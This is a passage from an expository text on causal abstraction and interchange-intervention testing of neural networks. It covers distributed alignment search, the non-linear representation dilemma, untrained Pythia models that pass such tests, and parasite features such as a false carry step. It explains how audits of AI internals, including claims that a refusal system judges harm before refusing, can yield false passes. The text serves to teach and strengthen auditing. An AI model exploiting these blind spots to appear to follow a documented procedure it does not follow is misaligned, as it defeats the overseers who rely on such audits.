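She takes (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source. On the base, all four units in the first row are 0, and the network answers "match". On the source, the first row is (1, 0, 0, 0). She runs the base again but replaces the first two units with their source values, 1 and 0. The second row becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network now answers "no match". The procedure gives the same answer, because B₁ is now 0 and no longer equals B₂, which is still 1.

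The source in this swap also gives "no match" when the network runs on it normally, so the tester would have seen the same change if she had mistakenly swapped a state that holds the final answer. A better swap uses (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source. The network answers "no match" to both, because each has one pair that is the same and one that differs. After the swap, the first row is (0, 1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 1). The total is −1.98, so the answer is "match". The procedure again predicts this, since the source's first pair and the base's second pair both differ. Swapping a state that holds the final answer would have given "no match".

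This network is small enough to check without running every swap. The output depends only on *a* and *b*, a swap of B₁ takes *a* from the source and *b* from the base, and the table above covers every combination. All 256 pairs of base and source therefore agree with the procedure for B₁, and so do all 256 for B₂. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* takes three shapes instead of two digits, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps for each comparison and 531,441 for both comparisons at once. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the match.

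### The definition of implementation

The relation between the hand-built network and the procedure is an example of constructive abstraction. To show that a simple model is a constructive abstraction of a detailed one, a researcher assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of variables in the detailed model, with no overlap, and gives a rule that translates the group's values. Some detailed variables can remain unassigned. The translation must then satisfy

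$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention *i* that it covers. L is the network, H is the procedure, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. This puts into symbols the earlier requirement that intervening before or after the translation gives the same result.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that any such simplification breaks down into three operations. The researcher ignores some variables, here the whole second row, and merges others into groups, such as the two units for B₁. Finally, she merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", whichever item was larger.

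The match between the network and the procedure covers only values that the units take on some input. No input makes both of the first two units 1. If a tester set them both to 1 by hand, the rule for B₁ would translate them as "same" because they are equal. With a second pair that is also the same, the network would output 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, meaning "no match", but the procedure predicts a match. This is a good reason to borrow values from real runs.

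Trained networks rarely assign a separate group of units to each step. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

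and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. It gets all four inputs right. Suppose that a tester assumes h₁ stands for p. She runs (0, 1) and replaces h₁ with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false", although p and q should now both be true.

The hidden units contain both inputs, but rotated by 20 degrees. If the tester rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. When the tester then swaps the first coordinate and rotates the result forward again, the total is 0.08 and the network outputs "true". Such a reversible change of coordinates is called a translation.

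Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two ideas to define implementation. A system implements a procedure if the procedure is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, with the translation drawn from a suitable class. That class might contain only rotations, all linear maps, or every reversible function. The claim that this network implements the documented procedure is therefore incomplete without a statement of which translations are allowed.

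### Searching a trained network for the steps

In the "p and q" network, the correct angle is easy to find because the weights contain it. A trained network with 16 hidden units could need a rotation in 16 dimensions, which nobody can find by looking at the weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find such a rotation automatically. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes a procedure and then looks for a place in the network that fits it. Distributed alignment search has five steps.

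1. Choose a procedure, the variables to look for (B₁ and B₂), a layer of the network, and how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Generate many combinations of base and source inputs, and use the procedure to work out the answer that each swap should produce.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation R and make every swap with R as the alignment map.
4. Compare the network's answers with the predicted ones and adjust R to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
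5. Measure interchange-intervention accuracy, preferably on swaps that played no part in adjusting R.

In symbols, with one source per swap, the search looks for the rotation that minimises

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{loss}\big(\text{network}_R(b \leftarrow s),\; \text{procedure}(b \leftarrow s)\big),$$

where b ← s means that the base b receives the variable's value from the source s. The number of dimensions in the first step is a nuisance, since the researcher has to try several. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it along with the rotation.

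Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples of the hierarchical equality task, representing each object by a list of random numbers. The network was correct on every test example, including those with objects absent from its training. They then searched for the two comparisons, using 640,000 swaps to adjust the rotation. The table gives the accuracy for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions for each variable. Chance is 0.50.

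| What the researchers looked for | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only the first comparison | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only the identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer holds two separate states that affect the answer as B₁ and B₂ would. Without a rotation, the best groups of neighbouring units found reached only 0.60, and the closest unrotated version of the learned map reached 0.73. The pattern across layers makes sense, because there is no reason to keep the two comparisons separate once the network has combined them. But the pattern depends on the kind of map, and it disappeared when Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more powerful maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

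These scores were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. The researchers also generated 19,200 test swaps, but the published table reports the training scores. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise 640,000 swaps.

The table also shows that the search can miss a rotation that works. A rotation that separates both comparisons perfectly should also work for the first comparison alone, yet the search for that comparison reached only 0.90. An auditor who gets a low score should repeat the search before concluding that a step is absent.

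As a control, the researchers searched networks with random, untrained weights, which answered at chance. The search could not raise accuracy in small networks, but it did when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains more structure for the search to use. The researchers treat this control as a check that the method cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The check is less reassuring for a language model with thousands of units than for a layer of 16.

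### A comparison that was two stored words

The same paper contains a case in which a perfect score was misleading. The researchers further trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". If both sentences contain a negation, the direction reverses, so "The people are not playing instruments" does not follow from "The people are not playing sitars".

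The procedure they tested works out how the two words are related, then checks for a negation and reverses the result if there is one. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, they found a rotation with an accuracy of 1.00, using 256 dimensions for the relation between the words and another 256 for the negation. An auditor could easily have stopped there and reported that the model compares the words and stores the result.

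Geiger, Wu and colleagues then kept the first rotation fixed and searched inside the 256 dimensions for the identities of the two words. The search succeeded almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. The supposed result of the comparison was what they call a "data structure" containing both words. Swapping both words changes everything that depends on their relation, so the swap had the predicted effect even though the network could compare the words later. The same search on the equality network scored 0.51, which suggests that this network had stored "same" or "different" and discarded the objects.

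The BERT scores are also weaker evidence in general, because the rotation has far more room to overfit than in the small network. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers, though not all of them affect the result, and the researchers had 24,000 training swaps for the full procedure. These published scores again come from the training swaps.

An auditor can use the second search directly. If a developer says that its system judges whether a request is harmful and stores the verdict, she can check whether the state said to hold the verdict splits into pieces of the request. If it does, the state holds the material for a judgement that the system has not yet made.

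### A circuit that skips the second comparison

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another system, M*, that is a harder case for their own definition. It does the task with three variables.

- D₁ compares items 1 and 2.
- D₂ works out the final answer directly from all four items.
- C copies D₂.

D₂ could be a lookup table with sixteen rows. No variable holds the result of comparing items 3 and 4. D₁ does hold a comparison, but nothing uses it, and the circuit would give the same answers without it.

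Even so, an observer can recover the missing comparison from the other two variables.

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | Are D₁ and D₂ equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | yes |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | no |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | no |

D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the two members of the second pair are the same. We can therefore describe the circuit with new variables, B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = [D₁ = D₂]. No information is lost, because we can recover D₂ as [B₁ = B₂]. Described this way, the circuit has the same causal organisation as the three-step procedure, so M* implements the procedure if the permitted class of translations includes this one.

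The earlier swap used the base (1, 1, 0, 0), with D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), with D₁ = 0. If the tester swaps only D₁, the answer stays "match" because D₁ has no effect, and the test fails. With the new variables, she takes B₁ = 0 from the source and keeps B₂ = 1 from the base. These convert back to D₁ = 0 and D₂ = [0 = 1] = 0. The circuit then answers "no match", as the procedure predicts, but only because she changed D₂, which is the final answer. The parasite feature for plural verbs also joined an idle state to one that controls the output.

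Allowing only linear maps would exclude this translation, at least in a simple version of the circuit. Suppose a hidden layer contains two numbers, D₁ and D₂, each +1 or −1, and the sign of D₂ determines the answer. Take a base and a source that both have D₂ = +1 but differ in D₁. The procedure predicts that swapping B₁ will reverse the answer, whether the base or the source has D₁ = +1. Under a linear map, the swap changes D₂ by an amount proportional to the difference in D₁. If the swap lowers D₂ when D₁ goes from −1 to +1, it raises D₂ when D₁ goes from +1 to −1, so it cannot make D₂ negative and reverse the answer in both cases. Linear maps still permit parasite features, so the restriction removes only some of the false matches.

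Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people will feel strongly that M* does not really carry out the procedure. They are still inclined to accept the broad definition because it guarantees control. For every question about what would happen if a step had a different result, some operation on the circuit produces the predicted outcome. They add that we might not want to explain an agent's success by a procedure it implements only in this sense, partly because the explanation may not hold for new kinds of input. They also find that no ordinary set of internal states in M* can stand for the result of a comparison in the procedure, so they have to identify that result with an operation on the circuit.

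### Looking for a separate checking step

Suppose a bank's documentation says that its system compares the name on a new account application with the passport, separately compares the address with a utility bill, and sends the file to an employee if only one pair matches. This is the hierarchical equality procedure with names and addresses instead of shapes. If the system works like M*, it compares the names and then decides directly from both names and both addresses whether an employee should see the file. It still sends the right files to employees, and under a permissive translation it passes every swap.

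For some purposes that is good enough. The bank could produce a correct record of which addresses matched by checking afterwards whether D₁ and D₂ were equal. But this record would be derived from the decision, so it could not be used to check the decision. Suppose a fault turns D₂ from 1 to 0 for a customer whose name and address both match. The recovered record would show an address mismatch, which is consistent with the wrong decision. In a system with a separate address comparison, the record would still show a match, and an auditor could see that the decision did not follow from it.

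An auditor who wants evidence of a separate check should therefore look at which states her swap overwrites, as well as whether the answer is right. In the hand-built network, she changes two units in the first row, and the later rows compute a new answer. In M*, she can get the right answer only by writing it into D₂. On a trained network, she can test whether the final answer is already readable from the layer where she makes the swap. If it is, and the swap changes the part she reads it from, she should repeat the test at an earlier layer. The address comparison could still take place there, inside whatever computes D₂, so one failed search at a later layer would not rule it out.

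## Untrained language models that pass the test

The circuit that skips the second comparison passes every swap only if the tester permits an unusual translation. If she permits every reversible translation, systems that are much less likely to be carrying out the procedure also pass, including language models with random weights. Philosophers raised a similar worry about computation in general long before anyone ran such a test.

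### A rock that refuses a request

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if the mapping between them is loose enough. Suppose a program reads a request, judges it harmful and refuses, while a rock in the morning sun warms from 10 to 12 to 14 degrees. If we let 10 degrees stand for reading, 12 for judging and 14 for refusing, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. With other labels, the same temperatures would match the steps of a different program.

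The trick works because we label a single sequence of events after it has happened. Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock because the labelling doesn't determine what the rock would have done with a harmless request. Geiger and colleagues recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that philosophers presumed such causal and what-if conditions would defeat the argument.

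Interchange interventions impose conditions of this kind, but they alone don't refute the triviality argument. Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a network meeting five assumptions matches any algorithm for its task under every interchange intervention, if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this an even stronger triviality argument than the original.

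### Five assumptions and a map that does the work

In plain words, the theorem assumes the following.

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
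4. The network is large enough to give every step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, meaning that it gives the correct answer to every input.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched for a large language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) meets the second assumption with probability 1 when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, although in practice such models seem able to produce every output. The fifth is needed because the algorithm and the network must also give the same answers when nobody intervenes. "Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that gives the right final answers, whatever steps it takes.

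To illustrate the proof with the refusal rule, suppose that the alignment map turns a layer's activations into three numbers, one for H, one for E and one spare. The person who builds the map gives each request its own code number and has the map put it in all three places. The knife question becomes (0.31, 0.31, 0.31) and the pipe-bomb question becomes (0.74, 0.74, 0.74). Because each number identifies the whole request, the builder can declare that 0.74 in the first place means "H = 1" and 0.31 means "H = 0". This works even if nothing in the network represents harm, as long as the layer's activations differ between the two requests.

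A tester swaps H from the bomb question into the knife question, which gives (0.74, 0.31, 0.31). No request produces this combination, so the builder can choose which activations it translates back into. The rule predicts a refusal for a harmful request without an exemption, so he chooses activations that make the network refuse. If the knife question had come from an exempt account, its code would have been, say, 0.52, and he would have translated (0.74, 0.52, 0.52) into activations that lead to an answer. He never runs out of unused activations, because the requests can be listed one by one while the possible activations form a continuum.

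Every swap now matches, but the map contains the refusal rule. The same method would work for a rule with quite different intermediate steps. The labels are no longer assigned after the fact, as they were with the rock, because the map fixes the result of every swap in advance. However, it does this by computing each result itself.

Sutter and colleagues compare this construction to extreme overfitting. It requires perfect knowledge of the network, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether a practical search would find one.

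### The equality task with stronger maps

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the hierarchical equality task with three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the search only chooses which ones to swap. The linear map is essentially the rotation from the original experiment. The non-linear map is a neural network that can be run backwards, with ten layers in the main comparison. The network under test was the same size as the one in the original experiment and answered more than 99% of questions correctly.

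The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy for the two comparisons again fell substantially in the third layer, but with the non-linear map it was close to perfect in every layer. A tester who used only the non-linear map would have had no reason to conclude that the comparisons happen early.

The researchers then tried a network with random weights. With the most complex map, the best of five attempts matched the two-comparison procedure on more than 80% of swaps at the first layer. The researchers adjusted the map on 1.28 million swaps and measured accuracy on new ones, so memorisation cannot explain this score. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually reached higher accuracy too.

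For one procedure, which stores the identity of the first object and works out the rest in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists if the network meets the assumptions. The network did seem to keep the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced identical hidden states. When the researchers trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it matched over 99% of them. When they trained it on the full training set, it never matched more than 55%, even of the swaps used to train it. The map probably had too little capacity for the function that the proof describes.

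Distances between inputs suggest why this function is hard to learn. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs that agreed on both comparisons were about half as far apart as the closest pairs that did not (0.085 against 0.16). In the third layer, they were about 45 times closer (0.00033 against 0.015). The network had moved inputs closer together when their differences no longer affected its answer. Geiger and colleagues treat the difficulty of learning such maps as general, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required operations. That matches the result for the first-object procedure, but the same kind of map learned the two-comparison procedure almost perfectly.

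### Matching a procedure that the model cannot carry out

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from the Pythia family, whose developers released snapshots from different stages of training. The models' task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana".

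The proposed procedure has one intermediate step, which checks whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to Kristi", or ABBA, as in the mango sentence. The procedure then outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. If a tester takes the mango sentence and swaps in the result "ABAB" from another sentence, the model should output "Kristi", so that Kristi gives the mango to Kristi.

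Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear map matched the procedure perfectly in untrained models of every size. In the two models that never learned the task, full training made the match worse. The researchers suggest that the hidden states of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to reach.

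The largest model began to do the task around training step 3,000. How early a map could match the procedure depended on the map's complexity.

| Alignment map | Match in the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | near-perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only as training advances |
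| Linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

For the smallest untrained model, the error barely changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of the search and then suddenly dropped, so an auditor who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a failure. The researchers also repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random starting point. For one version, they found no match even with complex maps, which they attribute mainly to poor training of the map.

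These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. A model that can only guess matched a correct procedure perfectly because the researchers scored runs with swaps, and every swap lets the map rewrite the hidden state. If a tester pairs a sentence with itself, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its own poor answer, but random pairs almost never include this case.

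A model that cannot do the task therefore does not implement the procedure exactly, even under the most permissive map. An auditor can detect such a model by reporting its ordinary accuracy next to the swap score, as Sutter and colleagues do. But auditors mostly examine systems that already do the task well, and ordinary accuracy does not show whether such a system uses steps other than the documented ones.

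### Untrained copies and unfamiliar names

A better safeguard is to run the same test on an untrained copy of the model, with the same kind of map and the same amount of searching. If both score 100%, as happened with the eight-layer map, the trained model's score is no evidence that it learned the procedure. If only the trained model does and the copy scores 55%, training has at least produced something that the search can use. Linear maps did better on this control because they came close to a perfect match only after training. But even they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

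Researchers had the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property of a text from a larger model's hidden states. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the hidden states. Some responded by measuring how much a probe could memorise, and others by weighing its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues think none of these proposals settled how powerful a probe should be.

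Unfamiliar inputs helped more in the Pythia experiment. Originally, the map's training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the untrained model's map had relied on particular names, while the trained model processed new names the same way as old ones.

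This is good evidence for testing on unseen inputs, but new inputs are not always enough. In the equality task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so practically every test input contained new objects. An untrained network still passed more than 80% of swaps. The test inputs have to differ in a relevant way from those used to find the map. To test for the refusal rule, an auditor could find the map using requests about weapons and drugs and test it on requests about fraud, or find it in English and test it in Finnish.

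### A network trained to follow one of two procedures

Neither safeguard deals with a competent system that gets the right answers by steps other than the documented ones. Sutter and colleagues examined this case with networks whose procedure they had chosen.

The task has the same logic as a refund policy. A shop gives a refund if the customer returns an item in time and either has a receipt or is a member. Its staff could apply the policy in two ways.

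- Early combination: check whether the return is in time *and* has a receipt, check whether it is in time *and* from a member, and give the refund if either is true.
- Late combination: check whether the return is in time, check whether there is a receipt *or* a membership, and give the refund if both are true.

Both procedures approve the same refunds. In the experiment, the three conditions were comparisons between objects, as in the equality task. The researchers trained one network to store the intermediate results of early combination in its second layer, and another to store those of late combination. They made swaps during training and adjusted each network until its answers agreed with its assigned procedure. Then they froze each network and tested it for both procedures.

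| Procedure the network learned | Linear map: early | Linear map: late | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early combination | near-perfect | about 0.75 | almost no difference |
| Late combination | about 0.65 | near-perfect | perfect for both |

The test identified the right procedure both times with a linear map but could not distinguish between the procedures with a non-linear map, even though the networks were fully competent and the researchers knew which procedure was right.

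Auditors can apply this by testing a rival procedure along with the documented one. If a company documents late combination and its system scores 98%, that score is much stronger evidence for late combination if early combination scores 65% than if it scores 97%. The score for late combination alone does not show whether early combination fits about as well. Comparing the system with an untrained copy does not show this either, because the copy might score lower on both procedures.

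However, this experiment favors linear maps, because the training method forced the network to keep each intermediate result in its own group of neurons, where a linear map could easily recover it. Ordinary training does not force this separation.

### The case for linear maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to permit only linear maps, which cannot assign an arbitrary code to each request or send unused combinations wherever the builder likes. This restriction is reasonable if networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations (the linear representation hypothesis). H might then be a direction in the hidden state, so that moving along it changes "harmless" to "harmful" whatever else the request contains.

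The hypothesis has considerable support. Geiger and colleagues list research on arithmetic, sentiment, truthfulness, syntax and board games that relies on linear maps. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Linearly encoded information also seems easier for later parts of a system to use. But researchers who look only with linear maps will mostly find linear structure, so the list is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

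Networks can encode information in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol as a list of numbers whose direction encoded which symbol it was and whose size encoded its position in the sequence. If a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay on the same line, one much further out than the other. No rotation puts them on separate axes, so a linear test for "the symbol in third place" could fail even though the network stores that information.

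Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A tester who allows only linear maps may miss a step that the system carries out, but if she allows any map, she can find whatever step she looks for. She could allow maps of intermediate complexity, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for Pythia, because the linear score rose and fell with the model's ability to do the task, but admit that they cannot formalize this intuition. They advise deciding case by case.

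An auditor has a reason to be stricter than a researcher, because a developer she wrongly fails can point her to a better map and explain why it suits the system, while probably nobody will recheck a wrong pass. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for confirming a claim, as long as she doesn't report a failure as proof that the step is missing. A pass with a linear map still isn't conclusive, since the parasite feature for plural verbs needed only a rotation.

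### Four formulas for one gate

Even a very small network can match several procedures. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks that compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. A computer can check every possibility for a network that small, so an incomplete search can't explain the result.

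The researchers first listed the network's circuits, meaning parts of it that produce the right outputs without the rest, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, 159 in all.

In another example, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* enumerates logical formulas for "exclusive or" up to a fixed depth, treating formulas that differ only in the order of their terms as the same. Four of the 56 formulas matched the network. The test excluded the other 52 but gave no basis for choosing among the four.

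Some of this freedom comes from deciding when a neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. If every sum above 0.5 counts as on, the neuron computes "or". If only sums above 1.5 count, it computes "and". The rest of the network limits which readings are possible, but it may leave more than one.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. The enumeration shows that a network's procedure can be unidentifiable even with complete data. According to the same paper, earlier work on circuits never states that it assumes identifiability, yet researchers routinely write that they have discovered "the circuit" for a task.

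An "exclusive or" gate is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, which rule out few hypotheses. A refusal system receives widely varied requests, which allow far more demanding swaps, but it also has many more neurons in which to find a match. Nobody can list all the possibilities in a system that large, so an auditor cannot know how many other procedures would have passed. She can say that the system matches the documented procedure and that it did not match the alternatives she tried.

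### Accepting that every network implements every algorithm

Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm for its task if every map is allowed, just as they were inclined to accept that the circuit M* implements the three-step procedure. They apply stricter requirements to explanation than to implementation, and they treat the proof as a method for controlling the network.

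The paper compares the theorem with older results, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results show that successful behaviour requires some corresponding internal structure, but they do not specify what that structure looks like or represents.

The recipe does offer control over the model's output, but that control is little help to an auditor. Someone with the eight-layer map could make an untrained Pythia model produce either name, because the map computes the right name and writes in a hidden state that leads to it. A developer's claim that its system judges harm before refusing is about what the system does when nobody is changing its hidden states.

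Allowing only natural groupings of physical states, or only states that represent the right things, might exclude some of the strangest maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that this restriction needs a justification beyond controlling the system and answering what-if questions, since even the strangest map lets us do both perfectly.

Their own stricter requirement is prediction. They find it hard to see what we could ask for beyond a causal match if we cared only about one fixed list of inputs to one system at one moment. But we usually observe a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know what it will do after further training, and have only a rough idea of where the task ends. An auditor faces all three problems when testing a few thousand requests on a model that the developer will update next month, using a notion of harm that nobody has fully defined.

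They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, first with shapes and faces. If she compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, we should conclude that what we took for a judgement of sameness was at best a judgement about shapes and faces.

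Research on language models gives this idea some support. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate the variables behind a model's answers. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version gave the price in Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict the model's behaviour on altered versions where other prediction methods failed.

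An auditor could use the same approach on the refusal rule. She would find a state for H using one set of requests, hold the map fixed, and write down what the state implies for a new set before looking at the model's replies. A map built from code numbers would give her no predictions, because it has no code for a request its builder never saw.

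## A false carry step found in a model that adds correctly

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof that every network matches every algorithm, but a linear map can still combine two directions in a hidden state that are unrelated when the model runs normally. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues find such combinations in unaltered language models. One combination looks like the carry step in addition, in a model that gets 99% of its sums right.

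### Two directions and a map that joins them

Every hidden state has a position along any given direction. Sutter and colleagues define two kinds of direction.

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs. All inputs for which some statement is true, such as "the subject is a woman", lie beyond a threshold on one side, and all the others lie beyond it on the other side.
- A steering direction moves the output. Pushing a hidden state far enough one way produces the output that the procedure gives when the statement is true, and pushing it far enough the other way produces the output for when it is false.

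A variable in a procedure depends on the input, and the output depends on it. A parasite feature also has these two properties, but they come from two directions that are causally unrelated in the model.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the output is on when b is positive and off otherwise. The value of a differs between inputs but never affects the output. A tester wants to show that a positive a turns the output on, and uses the map (a, b) → (a, b − a). The base state is (−1, −1) and the source state is (1, −1), so the output is off for both.

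1. The map turns the base into (−1, 0).
2. It turns the source into (1, −2).
3. The tester replaces the base's first mapped coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 0).
4. She translates back by adding the first coordinate to the second, which gives (1, 1).

The map kept *b* − *a* fixed, so raising *a* by 2 also raised *b* by 2. This made *b* positive and turned the output on, as the tester's procedure predicts. If she had swapped *a* without the map, the state would have been (1, −1) and the output would have stayed off.

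This example shows only a swap between the two classes of input. On the source input itself, the network's output is off, but under the procedure it should be on. Swapping between two inputs with positive *a* doesn't correct this mismatch.

The example also suggests swapping both mapped coordinates at once as a check. This puts the network into the source's own state, (1, −1), and the output stays off. The effect appears only when the tester takes one coordinate from each input.

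### What the theorem requires

With any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the base state as follows:

$$h^{s\to b} = h^b + \langle r,\, h^s - h^b\rangle\, w.$$

The term in angle brackets is the difference between source and base along direction r. The swap adds that amount along direction w. In a parasite feature, r is the discriminative direction and w includes some of the steering direction.

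Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists under three conditions. The model must have a discriminative direction for the inputs and a steering direction for the outputs, and the two classes must be compact and well separated. The separation matters because the map multiplies every difference by the same factor. That factor must be large enough for a difference between classes to move any state past the steering threshold, but small enough that a difference within a class doesn't change the output.

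Suppose that *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in one class and between −1.1 and −0.9 in the other, and that *b* is always −1. Differences in *a* between classes are at least 1.8, so a factor above 1/1.8, or about 0.56, pushes *b* past zero. Differences within a class are at most 0.2, so a factor below 5 keeps *b* below zero. Any map with a factor between about 0.56 and 5 therefore works.

For swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output stays the same. That output matches the procedure if the network already gives the procedure's answers. The theorem doesn't list this condition, which fails in the example above but nearly always holds for a model that adds correctly.

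A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot enlarge a difference, and it makes r and w the same direction. The classes must therefore lie further out along the discriminative direction than the steering threshold plus the greatest distance of any state along the steering direction. In the example, a 45-degree rotation moves the base from (−1, −1) only to (0, 0), which does not turn the output on. A rotation worked in the thought experiment because the gender neuron was at ±1 and the verb direction at only ±0.5.

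The printed proof for rotations subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the state to the wrong side. Adding the two directions gives the stated result under the same conditions.

### A verb that agrees with the subject's gender

Sutter and colleagues first looked in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, for a false grammar rule in which nouns for men take singular verbs and nouns for women take plural ones. Every subject was singular, as in "The woman next to the counter". The swap had to make "are" more likely after a male subject when the source subject was female. For swaps between subjects of the same gender, the training target was no change.

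The researchers compared plain rotations with a slightly larger class of maps, which they call rotation+linear. A rotation+linear map first rotates the whole hidden state, then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates, one of which the swap exchanges. In practice, the linear step only stretched or shrank the plane of those two coordinates along two perpendicular axes. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others.

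Rotations affected the verb somewhat, and rotation+linear had a stronger effect, especially at layer 4. The score is the logarithm of how much the swap raises the odds of the intended verb against the other. In Qwen2-1.5b, a model from another family, the best scores were 2.03 for rotations and 2.83 for rotation+linear, or about 8 and 17 times the original odds. The swap therefore influenced the output, but it may not have reversed the model's choice, because "is" could remain the likelier verb even after a 17-fold increase.

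In GPT2-Medium the two classes did about equally well, at 2.53 and 2.46. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations had found parasite features there. The rotations probably had, since English has no such rule.

Another of their experiments shows that testing with unfamiliar inputs, as advised earlier, can miss a parasite feature. Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and then had to name the overall sentiment. The researchers trained a map to make entertainment nouns produce "positive" and food nouns "negative". When they tested it on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swaps between the two categories still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The link between noun category and sentiment was false, but new words didn't expose it because the model's distinction between food and entertainment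 covers them too.

### Carrying the one

Carrying the one is a much more plausible step than gender controlling verb number, which no researcher would propose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a carry step for two-digit addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of studying the internals of language models. In their procedure, the model adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and a carry variable adds one to the tens if the ones digits sum to more than 9.

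Suppose the base is "The sum of 27 and 64 is", where 7 + 4 = 11 and the carry is 1. The source is 18 + 11, where the carry is 0. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the base's answer from 91 to 81.

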